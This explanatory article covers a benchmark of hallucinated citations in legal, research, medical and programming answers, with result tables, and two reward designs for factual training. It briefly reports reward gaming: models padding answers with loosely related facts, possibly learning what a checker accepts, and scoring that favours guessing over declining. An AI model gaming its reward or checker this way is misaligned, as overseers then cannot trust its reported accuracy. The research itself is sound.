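An automatic judge takes five claims from each answer and searches for the source each one cites. It reads the full text, including PDFs, and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. When two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand, the judge agreed with them on 97% of the references and 88% of the content. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

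The table shows the percentage of claims, or of whole answers for programming, that failed. Newer models have since replaced these.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
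| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most on legal cases and not at all on medical guidelines. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek except in programming, where the rate rose by 7 points. The older GPT-5 improved in all four fields. The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* that Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking did worst compared with their counterparts, but Fan and colleagues tested those two models only with reasoning on.

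These rates are far higher than the share of false statements in ordinary use. A true claim can still fail because the cited paper doesn't support it, and a model without web search has to produce its citations from memory. On research questions without web search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference and 83.9% had content that the source didn't support. With web search, these fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search reduced faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason unsupported content remained common is that the models couldn't open many of the papers, which were available mainly as PDFs.

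In the fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first answer reappeared in later ones. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details, which would raise the rate even if earlier errors had no effect. In programming, where the follow-ups tended to narrow the task, the rate fell.

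For legal cases only, the researchers also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | Different references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
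| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

The large change in GPT-5.2's rate came from turning reasoning on. The rise between low and medium effort could be partly chance, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and claims in the same conversation aren't independent. Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed, but the test didn't include Opus without reasoning, so this result shows only that extra effort didn't help.

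More effort also produced longer answers with more references. Opus 4.5 cited 46% more distinct sources at high effort than at low. Even if the error rate stayed the same, a lawyer checking every citation would therefore find more errors. The published rate doesn't reflect this increase because the judge checks at most five claims per answer.

### Changing the reward

Newer training methods try to keep the benefits of reasoning while making it more factual. Chen and colleagues, whose paper dates from July 2026, reward long answers with this formula:

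$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that an automatic check supports. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

Each term in the reward discourages a shortcut. Rewarding precision alone led models to write short answers with few details. Adding a reward for the number of correct facts encouraged them to pad their answers with loosely related facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Comparing the answer with a reference answer discourages this padding.

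With this reward, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests, while answers contained 23% more correct facts and were as helpful overall as before. Chen and colleagues trained the model with a faster version of the checker used in the final evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning what that checker accepts.

Wang and colleagues propose a training method for questions that a model answers better without reasoning. Standard reinforcement learning compares a reasoning chain only with other chains for the same question, so the best chain in a bad group still gets a positive signal. Their method adds answers given without reasoning to the group. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time with reasoning and 80% without it, and that right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. Among chains alone, the average score is −0.2, so a wrong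 chain falls 0.8 below it. In a group split evenly between the two modes, the average is 0.2, and the same wrong chain falls 1.2 below it. Training therefore discourages reasoning more strongly where direct answers are better. They report improvements over other methods on six factual tests with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without a loss in mathematics.

Neither reward gives a clear advantage to declining. Under the formula for long answers, an answer with no claims and one whose claims are all false both earn zero from the first two terms, so only the comparison with the reference answer can separate them. In the method of Wang and colleagues, every response that isn't correct earns −1, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success is better than declining. Giving 0 points for declining would change that, as it does on a test that penalises wrong answers.
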